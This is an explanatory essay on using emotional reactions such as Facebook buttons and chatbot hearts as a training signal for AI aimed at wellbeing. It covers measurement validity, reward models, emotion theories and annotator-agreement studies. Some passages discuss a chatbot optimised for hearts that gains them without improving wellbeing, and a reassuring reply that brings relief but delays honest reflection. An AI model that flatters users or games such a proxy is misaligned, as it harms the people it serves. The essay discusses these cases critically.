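# Emotional reactions on social platforms as a training signal for AI that aims at user wellbeing

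## What is being proposed, and what would make the signal reliable?

Social platforms and chatbots collect small reports from users, such as a heart on a message, an angry face under a news story, a mood word on a status update, or an answer to a one-question survey. Companies use these reports to decide which posts to show and, more recently, to train chatbots. Some researchers want AI systems that aim at their users' wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going. The proposal is to combine the two by using people's emotional reactions as the training signal (the data a learning system uses to decide which outputs to produce more often) for such systems.

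Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a bad day at work, gets a kind reply and reacts to it with a heart. The company stores the conversation and the reply with a label of 1, or 0 if the reply got no reaction. Engineers use many such records to train a model that estimates how likely a reply is to earn a heart, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score higher on that estimate. The first user's heart therefore partly shapes the reply that the next person with a bad day receives. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which they built at Meta around the Love reaction.

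A user has an experience and either reacts to it or, far more often, does nothing. The interface records a reaction, such as a tapped heart, as a label. A model predicts that label, and a system acts to raise the prediction, which changes the experience of the next user, who may also tap a heart. The user's feeling enters only at the start of this process, because every step after the label is recorded depends on the tap.

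Even turning a feeling into a label loses information. A user puts a heart on one message, but the warmth behind it may have built up over the whole conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of the feedback that users type into their chats, has the same problem because its method assigns each piece of feedback to the chatbot's latest response, although a user may mean an earlier one.

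Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing, which includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, while people and communities keep control over what counts as improvement. Neither paper proposes using the heart button to do this. Anderson and colleagues blame training on momentary approval for much of what goes wrong, and would rather follow up with users days or weeks later. Han and colleagues present the heart as a practical proxy for user satisfaction, which is narrower than wellbeing. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing people want. The open question is whether an immediate signal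 that is easy to collect can replace one that takes more effort and arrives much later.

### The kinds of report

These are all self-reports, in which a person uses a button, tag or survey answer to state what they feel or think. The reports differ a good deal in what the person is stating.

| Report | What the user does | Does it name an emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Taps love, haha, wow, sad or angry on a post or message | The button does; the user may or may not feel it |
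| Mood tag | Picks a word or face for their own current state | Yes |
| Thumbs rating | Gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No, only approval or disapproval |
| Item-level survey | Answers a question about one specific post or answer | Only if the question does |
| User-level survey | Answers a question about their overall experience, satisfaction or wellbeing | Only if the question does |

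A mood tag is the clearest case of a first-party label, an emotion label given by the person who feels the emotion. Much research on emotion in text instead uses third-party labels, which an outside human or machine annotator assigns afterward.

Surveys and reactions also differ in who answers. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They point out that platforms usually show an item-level survey to a random sample of users, whereas reactions come only from users who choose to react. Reactions are also visible to other people, so a sad face under a friend's post is partly a message to the friend. Surveys are sensitive to wording, though. Several workshop participants had found large differences between asking users whether a post makes them angry and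 asking whether it would make people angry.

Companies interpret these signals in their own ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's work on social chatbots, lists the user signals that the team tried. The team took a heart to indicate an "emotionally resonant" reply and a thumbs-up to indicate a "helpful or accurate" one. It took a further message within ten minutes as a sign of engaging, satisfactory content. These are reasonable guesses, but nothing about the buttons confirms them. Sending another message is engagement, an action a user takes on an item, rather than a report of how the user feels. Coming back to the product the next week is retention. Someone may do either while bored, lonely or annoyed.

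### Reliability and validity

In everyday speech, a reliable signal is one that people can trust, but measurement theory splits this into two properties. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when what it measures has not changed, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, illustrates the difference with someone who tries to gauge self-esteem by measuring people's index fingers. The results are almost the same every week, so the measure is very reliable, but it is not valid because finger length is unrelated to self-esteem.

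*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of an unreliable measure from American schools, where districts have used statistical models to score how much teachers add to their students' progress. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Repeating a measurement to check its reliability is harder with emotions because they change. According to the textbook chapter, a correlation of 0.80 or more between two rounds of the same questionnaire is good for a stable trait, but a low correlation over a month is no cause for concern in a mood measure. A fair check of heart reactions would be to show the same person the same message twice, close together, and see whether they tap the heart again.

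*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, puts the distinction in terms of error: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error one of validity. The difference matters a great deal for anyone with a lot of data. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as

measured height = true height + error

If errors in measuring height scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so the average stays too high however many profiles a researcher collects. Similarly, accidental taps mostly average out across a billion reactions, but if people tap hearts out of politeness, collecting more hearts won't show how they feel.

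Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree. Evidence for it builds up when a measure agrees with other well-tested measures of the same thing, predicts what it should, and does not turn out to track something else.

### Emotion, satisfaction and wellbeing

A measure is valid only for a particular target, and discussions of user reactions often confuse three: momentary emotion, satisfaction with a product, and wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which the three differ. A user keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy. The answer brings relief, which is a momentary emotion, and the user may well like the chatbot for it, which is satisfaction with a product. Over several weeks, though, the same answer can harm the user by delaying an honest look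 at the situation. Unpleasant experiences can also improve wellbeing, as when an athlete's painful gym session adds to a life that is going well.

Psychologists and statisticians have standard ways to measure the wellbeing part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for national statistics offices. Its first chapter, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divides people's own experience of their lives into affect (feelings and emotional states), life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), and eudaimonia, a sense of living well that includes purpose and autonomy. The questions themselves are in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025):

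- For felt emotion over time, people keep a diary of the day's activities and answer for each one, "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?", on a scale from −3 to +3.
- For life satisfaction, the item is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", from 0 to 10.
- For purpose, people rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". For autonomy, they agree or disagree with "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life".

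A heart reaction most resembles one entry in the diary. It differs greatly from an answer to the life satisfaction question, which the guidelines explicitly separate from the respondent's current emotional state. The guidelines also restrict questions about yesterday's feelings to surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. This is a problem for a system that would tailor itself to one user based on a few reactions. A sad or angry reaction also doesn't show by itself that anything is wrong. The OECD treats negative emotions as a normal part of a healthy life, and looks for risk to mental health in feelings that persist over weeks.

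Even a perfect set of answers would cover only subjective wellbeing, which is one component of the OECD's wider framework, alongside income, health, safety, social connections and other conditions of life.

### Ranking systems and reward models

A reaction can steer a system in two main ways, depending on whether the system selects existing items or writes new ones.

A ranking system selects. For each post that a user might see, it predicts the probability that the user will take various actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top of the feed:

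score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30 (0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 10). A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.40, so it ranks higher. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this procedure in Twitter's released code. xAI's *X Algorithm* describes a newer version in which a model based on the company's Grok makes the predictions, which are still weighted and combined into a final score. Facebook at one time gave emotional reactions their own weights in such a formula. The weights reflect what the company thinks each action is worth and can't be derived from users' behaviour.

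A chatbot writes new replies, so there is no fixed set to rank. Engineers also can't train it directly on the number of hearts, because people produce that number and no equation connects it to the chatbot's internal settings. Instead, they train a reward model to predict a rating or reaction, then train the chatbot to write replies that get higher predicted scores.

In the usual form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two replies and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. With hearts, the model instead predicts whether a user will give one. If *p* is the predicted probability of a heart, the penalty is −log *p* when the user gives one and −log(1 − *p*) otherwise. For a prediction of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1 with a heart and 2.3 without one, so training pushes the model towards accurate probabilities.

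The model's accuracy applies only to predicting heart reactions. The chatbot is trained to produce responses that the model predicts will get them, and the reactions are a proxy for feelings, which are themselves a proxy for wellbeing. An error in the prediction or in either proxy carries over into what the chatbot learns.

### The case for the signal, and two tests

Reactions are an appealing training signal because they cost little to collect. People produce them in ordinary use, and large services gather far more of them than any survey could. They also come from the users themselves, whereas the standard method relies on paid annotators. Han and colleagues object that these annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities.

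Annotators' judgements are also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging, then tested reward models before and after training on such judgements. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to between 71% and 73%. Against a single annotator's choices, it barely changed, going from 59% to between 59% and 62%, because those choices were too noisy to show that the models had learned anything.

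A reaction is also tied to a particular message, which probably matters more than the price. If a user reports higher life satisfaction after a month, it is very hard to work out which of several hundred replies helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and see it as one reason developers fall back on quick, plentiful proxies.

The case against using reactions is that people react for many reasons besides what they feel, and those who react may differ from those who don't. A system trained to get heart reactions may also learn to get them in ways that don't improve anyone's wellbeing, or that harm it.

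These objections call for separate tests. One is whether reactions, when nothing depends on them, match what people feel and how their lives are going, as judged by other measures. Live platforms rarely offer clean evidence on this, because the ranking has already chosen what people see. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to infer how the quality of posts relates to engagement from only the posts that a ranked feed has shown.

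The other is validity under optimisation, or whether the match holds when a system works to raise the reactions and can influence the people who give them. Jacobs and Wallach have a related idea, consequential validity, which covers the effects of using a measure. In their teacher example, when school districts used the scores to decide on funding and jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test, which made students' results less informative about teaching than before.

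Heart reactions could also stop tracking wellbeing once a system is trained to increase them. A rising count of hearts would not reveal this, because it would show only that the optimisation worked. A proper test would randomly assign users to a system trained to increase reactions or to one without that training, then compare the two groups' wellbeing using questions not used in training.

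## Can people agree on which emotion is present?

To check whether an angry face under a post matches anger, we need some idea of what anger is and how to tell that someone feels it. Psychologists have argued over this for more than half a century, and their answers lead to different kinds of label. On one view, a careful stranger can tell what a person feels and give it a single name, while on another, the person's own word is the closest thing to a correct answer.

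### Five accounts of emotion

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, held that a few basic emotions are universal and that each has its own facial expression. He usually listed six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In 1969 Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen reported that people in cultures with and without writing picked the predicted emotion for photographs of faces, although the literate groups agreed more. To check whether people had learned these expressions from films and magazines, Ekman and Friesen told stories to people in New Guinea who had seen little of either, and asked which of three photographs fitted each story. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the fear story, in which a wild pig stands in the doorway of a house that has no knife, axe or bow in it. Ekman (1993) adds that Carroll Izard, who was running similar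 studies without Ekman's knowledge, let people describe the faces in their own words and still found agreement across cultures for most emotions.

On this account, a label is one word from a short list, it is either right or wrong, and an outsider can supply it. The list can grow, though. Some fifteen years later, Ekman and Friesen found an expression for contempt. They had expected it to be specific to one culture, but people in ten cultures recognised it.

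*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on the original six emotions and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, so a scowl is poor evidence of anger in any one person. In one experiment it describes, researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. Only 24% of the infants made the face that the theory assigns to anger, while 54% made the one for surprise. Most photographs in this literature also show actors posing the expression. When viewers agree that such a face looks angry, this shows that they share an idea of what angry faces look like, not that they can detect anger.

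Ekman's side can reply that the 1969 paper already allowed for cultures having different rules about displaying emotion, so an angry person with a straight face is no counterexample. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who needs labels, because an observer can't read a hidden emotion. People probably have even more control over what they show in a post than over what they show on their faces.

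Robert Plutchik, another American psychologist, arranged eight primary emotions in a wheel, each facing its opposite: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation. Each emotion varies in intensity, with anger ranging from annoyance to rage. Emotions also blend, as joy and trust do in love. A label in this scheme therefore needs to give the emotion's intensity as well as its name, and often a second emotion too. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for the part about intensity. When people labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, annoyance tended to be associated with anger, and nervousness with fear.

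The psychologist James Russell's circumplex model replaces emotion words with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal runs from calm to activated, and every feeling has a place on the circle they define. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a paper on how people experience sound, notes that much the same two dimensions recur when people report their feelings. A label is then a pair of numbers, and the first resembles the pleasantness rating in the OECD's diary question. Fear and anger get similar numbers because both are unpleasant and highly aroused, yet a system meant to help would have to treat a frightened user and an angry one differently. Russell acknowledged that his model was not a rich enough account of full emotional episodes. Researchers can add a third scale, dominance, to separate people who feel in control from people who don't, though raters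 find it hard to use consistently.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the first author of the review of facial expressions, thinks people construct emotions. In her view, infants start with feelings that are only pleasant or unpleasant, calm or aroused, and learn from those around them to sort these into anger, shame or pride. Cultures may sort them differently, and one instance of a person's anger need not feel or look like the next. If she is right, an emotion label records how someone categorised an experience, and a stranger who disagrees has no independent standard to check it against.

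People in New Guinea matched many faces to the expected stories, which seems to count against the view that each culture builds its own emotion categories. Barrett and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to the method. They cite a 2002 analysis that pooled 87 experiments, 83 of which had participants choose from a short list of emotion words. When people choose their own words, they give the expected one less often, especially for spontaneous expressions. They also give the same word to many different faces, 17 in the case of happiness. Agreement still exceeds chance, which is hard to explain if emotion categories are purely local inventions, but it is too weak to establish what a particular person feels.

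The newest of the five accounts is Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They had people watch short videos, 2,185 in all, and report what they felt. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses the data, 853 people took part. Some answered yes or no to 34 emotion words, while others rated their experience on 14 scales such as valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner found 27 separate patterns of response that recurred when different people watched the same clips. The categories have no firm borders, and reports shade from anxiety into fear, then horror, then disgust. A faithful label would therefore be a profile, such as mostly fear with some disgust.

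That gradient fits poorly with Plutchik's wheel, which puts fear and disgust three places apart. Plutchik allowed blends of emotions that are not neighbours, so his scheme can accommodate the finding, but a scheme that permits so many blends rules out very little. The study also fits poorly with the circumplex, because the 14 scales could not account for all the differences between the categories. A defender of the circumplex could reply that words may do better simply because people have far more practice naming emotions than rating their arousal.

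Barrett and others objected that Cowen and Keltner's analysis was confirmatory, meaning that their choice of words had in effect determined the categories. Cowen and Keltner replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018) that their statistical technique estimates the number of patterns from the answers, without a preset target. They seem right about the number, since they offered 34 words and got 27 patterns. But another limit matters more for a training signal. The 27 patterns came from the combined answers of between 9 and 17 people per clip, which doesn't show that one person, on one occasion, can tell 27 feelings apart.

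Researchers often draw up a list of emotions to suit the study. For *Understanding Morning Emotions by Analyzing Daily Wake-Up Alarm Usage*, they first asked 29 people how they felt in the morning and sorted the answers into hopeful, happy, peaceful, refreshed, annoyed, tired, depressed, nervous and no emotion. Only "happy" is also on Ekman's list. Even a good list can force an arbitrary choice. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* gives the example of an unexpected gift from a close friend, which may leave a person both surprised and happy. If the form accepts only one answer, two people who feel the same can pick different words, and a researcher will count them as disagreeing.

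### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters read the same 100 posts and each marks 20 as angry, with 12 posts in common. Each marked 8 posts that the other didn't, and neither marked the remaining 72. They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 posts, or 84%.

That sounds good, but raters who marked posts at random would also agree most of the time, because both would leave most posts unmarked. The probability that both mark a given post is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that neither does is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone produces 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

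kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare emotions. If two raters each mark one post out of 100 as grief but pick different posts, they agree on 98% of posts, yet their kappa is slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but starts from disagreement:

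alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works for any number of raters, and it lets researchers count partly matching labels as partial disagreement. If one rater marks a message as annoyed and disappointed and another marks it only as annoyed, they share one label out of two, and one common scoring rule counts this as half a disagreement.

Both statistics measure reliability, meaning how consistent raters are with each other. Raters who misread a message in the same way will score well on either.

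### How well outside readers agree with each other

Demszky and colleagues built GoEmotions to train software that recognises emotion in text. It contains 58,009 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions plus neutral. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment, without seeing its author or the forum it came from, and marked every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If no two of them agreed on any label, two more raters read the comment. In the end, at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed on one for only 31%.

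Agreement varied widely between emotions. Demszky and colleagues calculated kappa from two randomly chosen ratings of each comment. They also correlated each rater's judgements with the average of the other raters' judgements, and they prefer this measure because the number of raters per comment varies.

| Emotion | Cohen's kappa | Correlation with other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 0.645 |
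| Love | 0.555 | 0.446 |
| Amusement | 0.474 | 0.482 |
| Admiration | 0.468 | 0.535 |
| Fear | 0.394 | 0.266 |
| Sadness | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Anger | 0.307 | 0.207 |
| Joy | 0.301 | 0.296 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| Disappointment | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Nervousness | 0.144 | 0.164 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 0.162 |

Agreement (kappa) averages about 0.29 across all 27 emotions and exceeds 0.5 only for gratitude and love. Vocabulary explains much of the difference between emotions. Grateful people write "thanks" and amused people write "lol", but only "died" and "rip" had a strong statistical link to grief.

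If anything, these figures overstate agreement, because during two pilot rounds the team dropped several emotions, including boredom and calmness, that raters seldom chose or could not agree on. That makes sense for a labelling project, but a list that suits annotators may leave out states that matter for wellbeing, such as whether a user is bored or calm.

Demszky and colleagues, including Cowen, also found that all 27 emotions were statistically distinct, even though the kappa for grief was only 0.095. Both results are possible because the dataset is large. Across tens of thousands of comments, even slight agreement is enough to show that raters use "grief" and "sadness" differently, but it is far too slight to justify trusting one rater's label for a single comment.

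### How well they agree with the author

GoEmotions has no labels from the people who wrote the comments, so we can't tell whether raters who agreed were also right. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' own labels with those of outside raters. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list they believed each post expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

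Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the human annotators and another among the models, then compared each with the labels the writers gave their own posts. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. It was relatively high for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for relief, realisation and approval.

They also used a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotators found. F1 is high only when both are high:

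F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated an F1 score for each emotion and took the plain average, or macro F1, so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

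The models' lead came entirely from recall. They selected more emotions and so matched more of the authors' choices, but each label was no more likely to be correct than a similar annotator's. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well read posts better, but no reader can identify a feeling that the post doesn't show. One author, for example, introduced a pet dove in a short, friendly sentence and labeled the post as love, excitement and optimism.

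Post authors also tended to report several emotions at once. They marked about 6% of the posts as neutral. Of the rest, about 62% had at least two labels and 22% had four or more, so an annotator who correctly named one emotion would often have missed most of the labels. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven groups, F1 rose to 0.45 for dissimilar annotators, 0.47 for similar ones and 0.54 for the models. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, therefore explains only part of the gap.

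Li and colleagues asked post authors what emotion a post expressed, not what they felt when they wrote it. Someone who is miserable can write a cheerful birthday message and truthfully tick "joy". Some of the posts were also up to a year old. Agreement about the feelings themselves would probably be even lower. Members of the research team also judged 9.2% of the post authors' labels to be clear mismatches with the post, but kept them because no outsider can verify what an author feels.

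*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) came somewhat closer to felt emotion by studying people in conversation. Each of 179 Dutch speakers played a customer in 12 written chats with what they believed was an automated service agent. A student actually typed the replies and tried to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. After the last chat, participants labelled their own messages from the first one, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement among the annotators reached an alpha of 0.61, but their agreement with the participants averaged only 0.21.

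The mismatches varied by emotion. Where either side reported relief, fear or admiration, the label came from the participant alone more than 70% of the time. For desire, it came from the annotator alone in 91% of cases, and for gratitude in 56%. Labat and colleagues suspect that the annotators relied on explicit wording such as "want" and "thank you". A customer who types "thank you" to end a chat may only be polite. This casts some doubt on the best result in GoEmotions, the high agreement on gratitude, because raters may have recognized the word "thanks" whether or not the writer felt grateful.

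Not all of this gap reflects hidden feelings. Only the annotators had been trained, so a customer who wanted a refund may never have thought of that as an emotion called desire. Participants were also acting out scenarios that the researchers had written, and the full set of chats took about an hour and a half, so their memory of the first one had time to fade. But Labat and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people described events that had once caused them a particular emotion. There, too, readers agreed more with each other than with the writer about how the writer had appraised the event.

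### What low agreement does and doesn't show

Some disagreement is simply error. Li and colleagues found annotators who had ticked "neutral" together with several emotions, and removed those who did so often. Asking annotators to label the same posts again would expose more errors, because careless annotators would contradict themselves.

Other disagreement comes from the text. "I love morning classes" can be sincere or sarcastic, and a reader who doesn't know the writer has to guess. In GoEmotions, where raters saw short comments without their context, they agreed less on grief than on any other emotion. In the study by Li and colleagues, where annotators saw screenshots of whole posts, often with pictures, grief was among the emotions they agreed on most. Context is the most likely explanation for this difference, but the raters and the posts also differed.

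Readers can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Annotators who shared an author's background did slightly better, and Barrett and colleagues report a similar advantage for people who judge faces from their own culture. If readers from different backgrounds consistently see different emotions in a message, a majority vote hides the difference. Demszky and colleagues removed any label that only one rater had chosen before they trained their model, which reduced noise but also discarded any correct label that only one rater had chosen.

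None of this discredits self-report. When a customer reports relief and three strangers see none, the customer probably knows something the strangers don't. Outsiders could fairly check a self-report only if they had comparable access to the feeling. Of the five accounts, only Ekman's comes close to implying that they do, and only for faces. A developer who trains a system on third-party labels is therefore teaching it how messages look to strangers. First-party labels avoid this problem, although what a person reports by tapping a button is a separate question.

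The gap does not show that self-reports are accurate either. *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* argues that people's answers reflect language, convention and how they want to appear, as well as what they feel. Someone who agrees with "I often feel sad" may be describing how they see themselves in general rather than recalling particular times they felt sad. Self-reports need to be checked for reliability and validity like any other measure.

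### How unreliable labels weaken a correlation

Unreliable labels also make it harder to find out whether emotions track wellbeing. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A weak correlation between emotion labels and wellbeing may partly reflect unreliable labels. Suppose the true correlation between an emotion and wellbeing is 0.5, the emotion label has a reliability of 0.4 and the wellbeing questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be only about 0.28, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.8 (about 0.57). Even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.57.

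Averaging labels from several raters improves reliability. If one rater's label has a reliability of 0.4 and the raters' errors are independent, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.67, which would raise the observed correlation from 0.28 to about 0.37. This is harder with first-party labels, because only the person who had the feeling can provide them. Any extra labels must come from that person at other times, so the average describes how they usually feel rather than how they felt about one message.

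The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If some users answer every question positively, their emotion labels and wellbeing scores will rise together, and the observed correlation may exceed the true one. Researchers must also choose the right reliability figure. The alpha of 0.21 from the customer-service study measures how well two different people's views of a message agree, not how consistently participants report their own feelings. Using it instead of the 0.4 to correct the observed 0.28 would wrongly put the true correlation at about 0.7.

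## Does pressing a reaction button report a feeling?

In those studies, people labelled their own posts and chats because researchers had asked them to. Someone reacting to a Facebook post picks from a short menu that the company designed, usually while scrolling, and friends can see the choice. Both the menu and the audience limit what we can learn about the person's feelings from the choice.

### How Facebook chose the buttons

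Facebook introduced the Like button in 2009, and people soon ran into posts it didn't suit, such as news of a death. Many asked for a Dislike button. Kokalitcheva reported in *Facebook's Iconic 'Like' Button Gets More Emotional* (2016) that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected the idea largely because he thought it would make bullying easier. In February 2016 the company instead added five reactions next to Like: Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry.

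Julie Zhuo, Facebook's vice president of product design, describes the research behind the site's reaction buttons in Stanford eCorner's *Expanding Reactions on Facebook* (2016). Her team had users go through their feeds and say what they felt about each story. Users liked being able to respond with one gesture, and wanted other emotions to be as easy to express. The team then looked at comments made up of stickers, emoji, or one or two words, such as "awesome" or "that sucks". The most common responses became buttons. Sammi Krug, the product manager, writes in *Reactions Now Available Globally* (2016) that the company also ran focus groups and surveys for more than a year.

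Facebook also consulted Dacher Keltner, the psychologist who later worked with Cowen on the 27 categories of emotion. His team sent 43 ideas, and Facebook launched four of them plus Love, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s Long, Psychological Journey To Reactions*. In Wired's *Facebook Reactions, the Totally Redesigned Like Button, Is Here*, Keltner says that capturing the complexity of human emotion would take 20 to 25 reactions, including ones for fear and relief, which was too many for a quick menu. According to a longer extract from the Wired article, in Dotlaunch's *Facebook Reactions, The All New Like Button, Is Here* (2016), the team cut what it saw as duplicates, such as sympathy and sadness, or joy and love. These pairs may be similar enough for a designer to merge, but they are very different to anyone who wants to know how the user feels, because people can sympathise with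 a friend without being sad themselves.

The company also wanted every button to mean the same thing in every country. A trial in Ireland and Spain included a seventh button, "Yay", which Facebook dropped because people in some countries weren't using it. "Confused" also did badly in tests. Zhuo told the Los Angeles Times that even a plain happy face was "a little bit ambiguous" (*Facebook rolls out Reactions, letting users move beyond ‘like’*, 2016). As a result, Facebook has no button for simply being happy.

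Keltner told Popular Science that the reactions "come straight out of Darwin", and the magazine also traces them to Ekman's work on faces. The final set fits Zhuo's account better. Angry, Sad and Wow correspond to Ekman's anger, sadness and surprise, and Love and Haha cover parts of happiness, but fear and disgust have no button. Their absence would be odd if Facebook had been trying to cover the basic emotions, but it makes sense if the company was choosing the things people most often say to each other under posts.

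A menu built from comments is also likely to miss feelings that people rarely comment about. For *Emotion in Social Media* (2017), a doctoral thesis, Panger had Facebook and Twitter users report their feelings repeatedly over a week. The emotions that people rated highest while browsing Facebook were calm, relaxed, at ease, peaceful and happy, none of which has a button. The buttons are for responding to a particular post, and calm is more of a background mood. But background mood is a large part of wellbeing, and a system that learns only from reactions would learn almost nothing about it.

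At launch, Facebook treated all the reaction buttons, including Angry, as the same signal rather than as reports of different emotions. DW's *Facebook's "reactions" go global* (2016) quotes the company as saying that it would take any reaction, just as it took a Like, as a sign that the user wanted more of the same.

### Only one choice

Facebook lets each user give a post only one reaction, although people often feel several emotions at once. Wisniewski, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem when they labelled 3,000 user comments for *Happiness and Fear*. The comments came from Zuckerberg's two announcements of the reaction buttons, half from before the worldwide launch and half from after it. Two researchers read each comment and gave it a single emotion, to mirror the design of the buttons. They agreed on 66% of the comments (a kappa of 0.59). When both saw an emotion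 but disagreed about which, most often one chose happiness and the other fear, or one chose anger and the other sadness.

Many commenters expressed both happiness and fear, because they were pleased with the new buttons after dreading a Dislike button. The researchers could give each comment only one label, so they had to discard one of the two emotions, and a reaction button would do the same. Fear also came up often in these comments, but there was no reaction for it, so someone who wanted to express it would have had to choose Wow, Sad or Angry.

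Geboers, Stolero and colleagues (2020), in *Why Buttons Matter*, looked for mixed feelings in reaction totals. They analyzed 6,409 photo posts from the Syrian Revolution Network, a large opposition page, excluding Likes. On about 48% of the posts, no single reaction reached 70% of the total. Posts with many Sads also tended to have many Angrys (a correlation of 0.74), especially photos of fires and bombed buildings. They think people were expressing frustration and helplessness, which have no button. That's plausible, but totals can't establish it, because a post with 100 Sads and 100 Angrys may have had 200 viewers who each felt both emotions, or two groups of 100 who each felt only one.

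### A reaction is also a message

Digital Trends' *Facebook reactions now rolling out globally* explains that Facebook notifies a post's author when someone reacts to it. Other people can open a list of who pressed which button. So reacting always communicates something to the author, whatever else it does.

Wisniewski and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people used Likes to show they were around, give support and keep relationships going, which the literature calls social grooming. Some people used them as bookmarks. Someone can do any of these things without feeling much about the post. Other researchers found that the same click meant different things on different platforms and to different users.

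The five new buttons let people send more specific messages. Among the comments in favour of them, 27% welcomed a way to show empathy. One user had always wondered how to respond briefly to sad news, and found it "gross" to see a million likes on a tragedy. Several people wanted something warmer, such as a virtual hug or a Support button. They were talking about comforting a friend, which people can do sincerely while feeling fine themselves. Others worried that an Angry reaction to bad news might look like anger at the person who posted it.

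These comments are limited evidence. Wisniewski and colleagues chose those that Facebook ranked highest, mostly by likes and replies, so popular opinions are overrepresented. Half were written before most people could use the buttons. The comments show what people wanted to say with a reaction, but nobody asked the commenters what they felt when they gave one.

Geboers and colleagues argue that people "stage" their reactions. On this view, users know that others are watching, notice which emotions others have shared, and choose a reaction that fits in or stands out. The researchers say they are not studying felt emotion. They take the idea of staging from earlier work, and they can't test it with their data, because people who sincerely feel the same way would also produce matching reactions.

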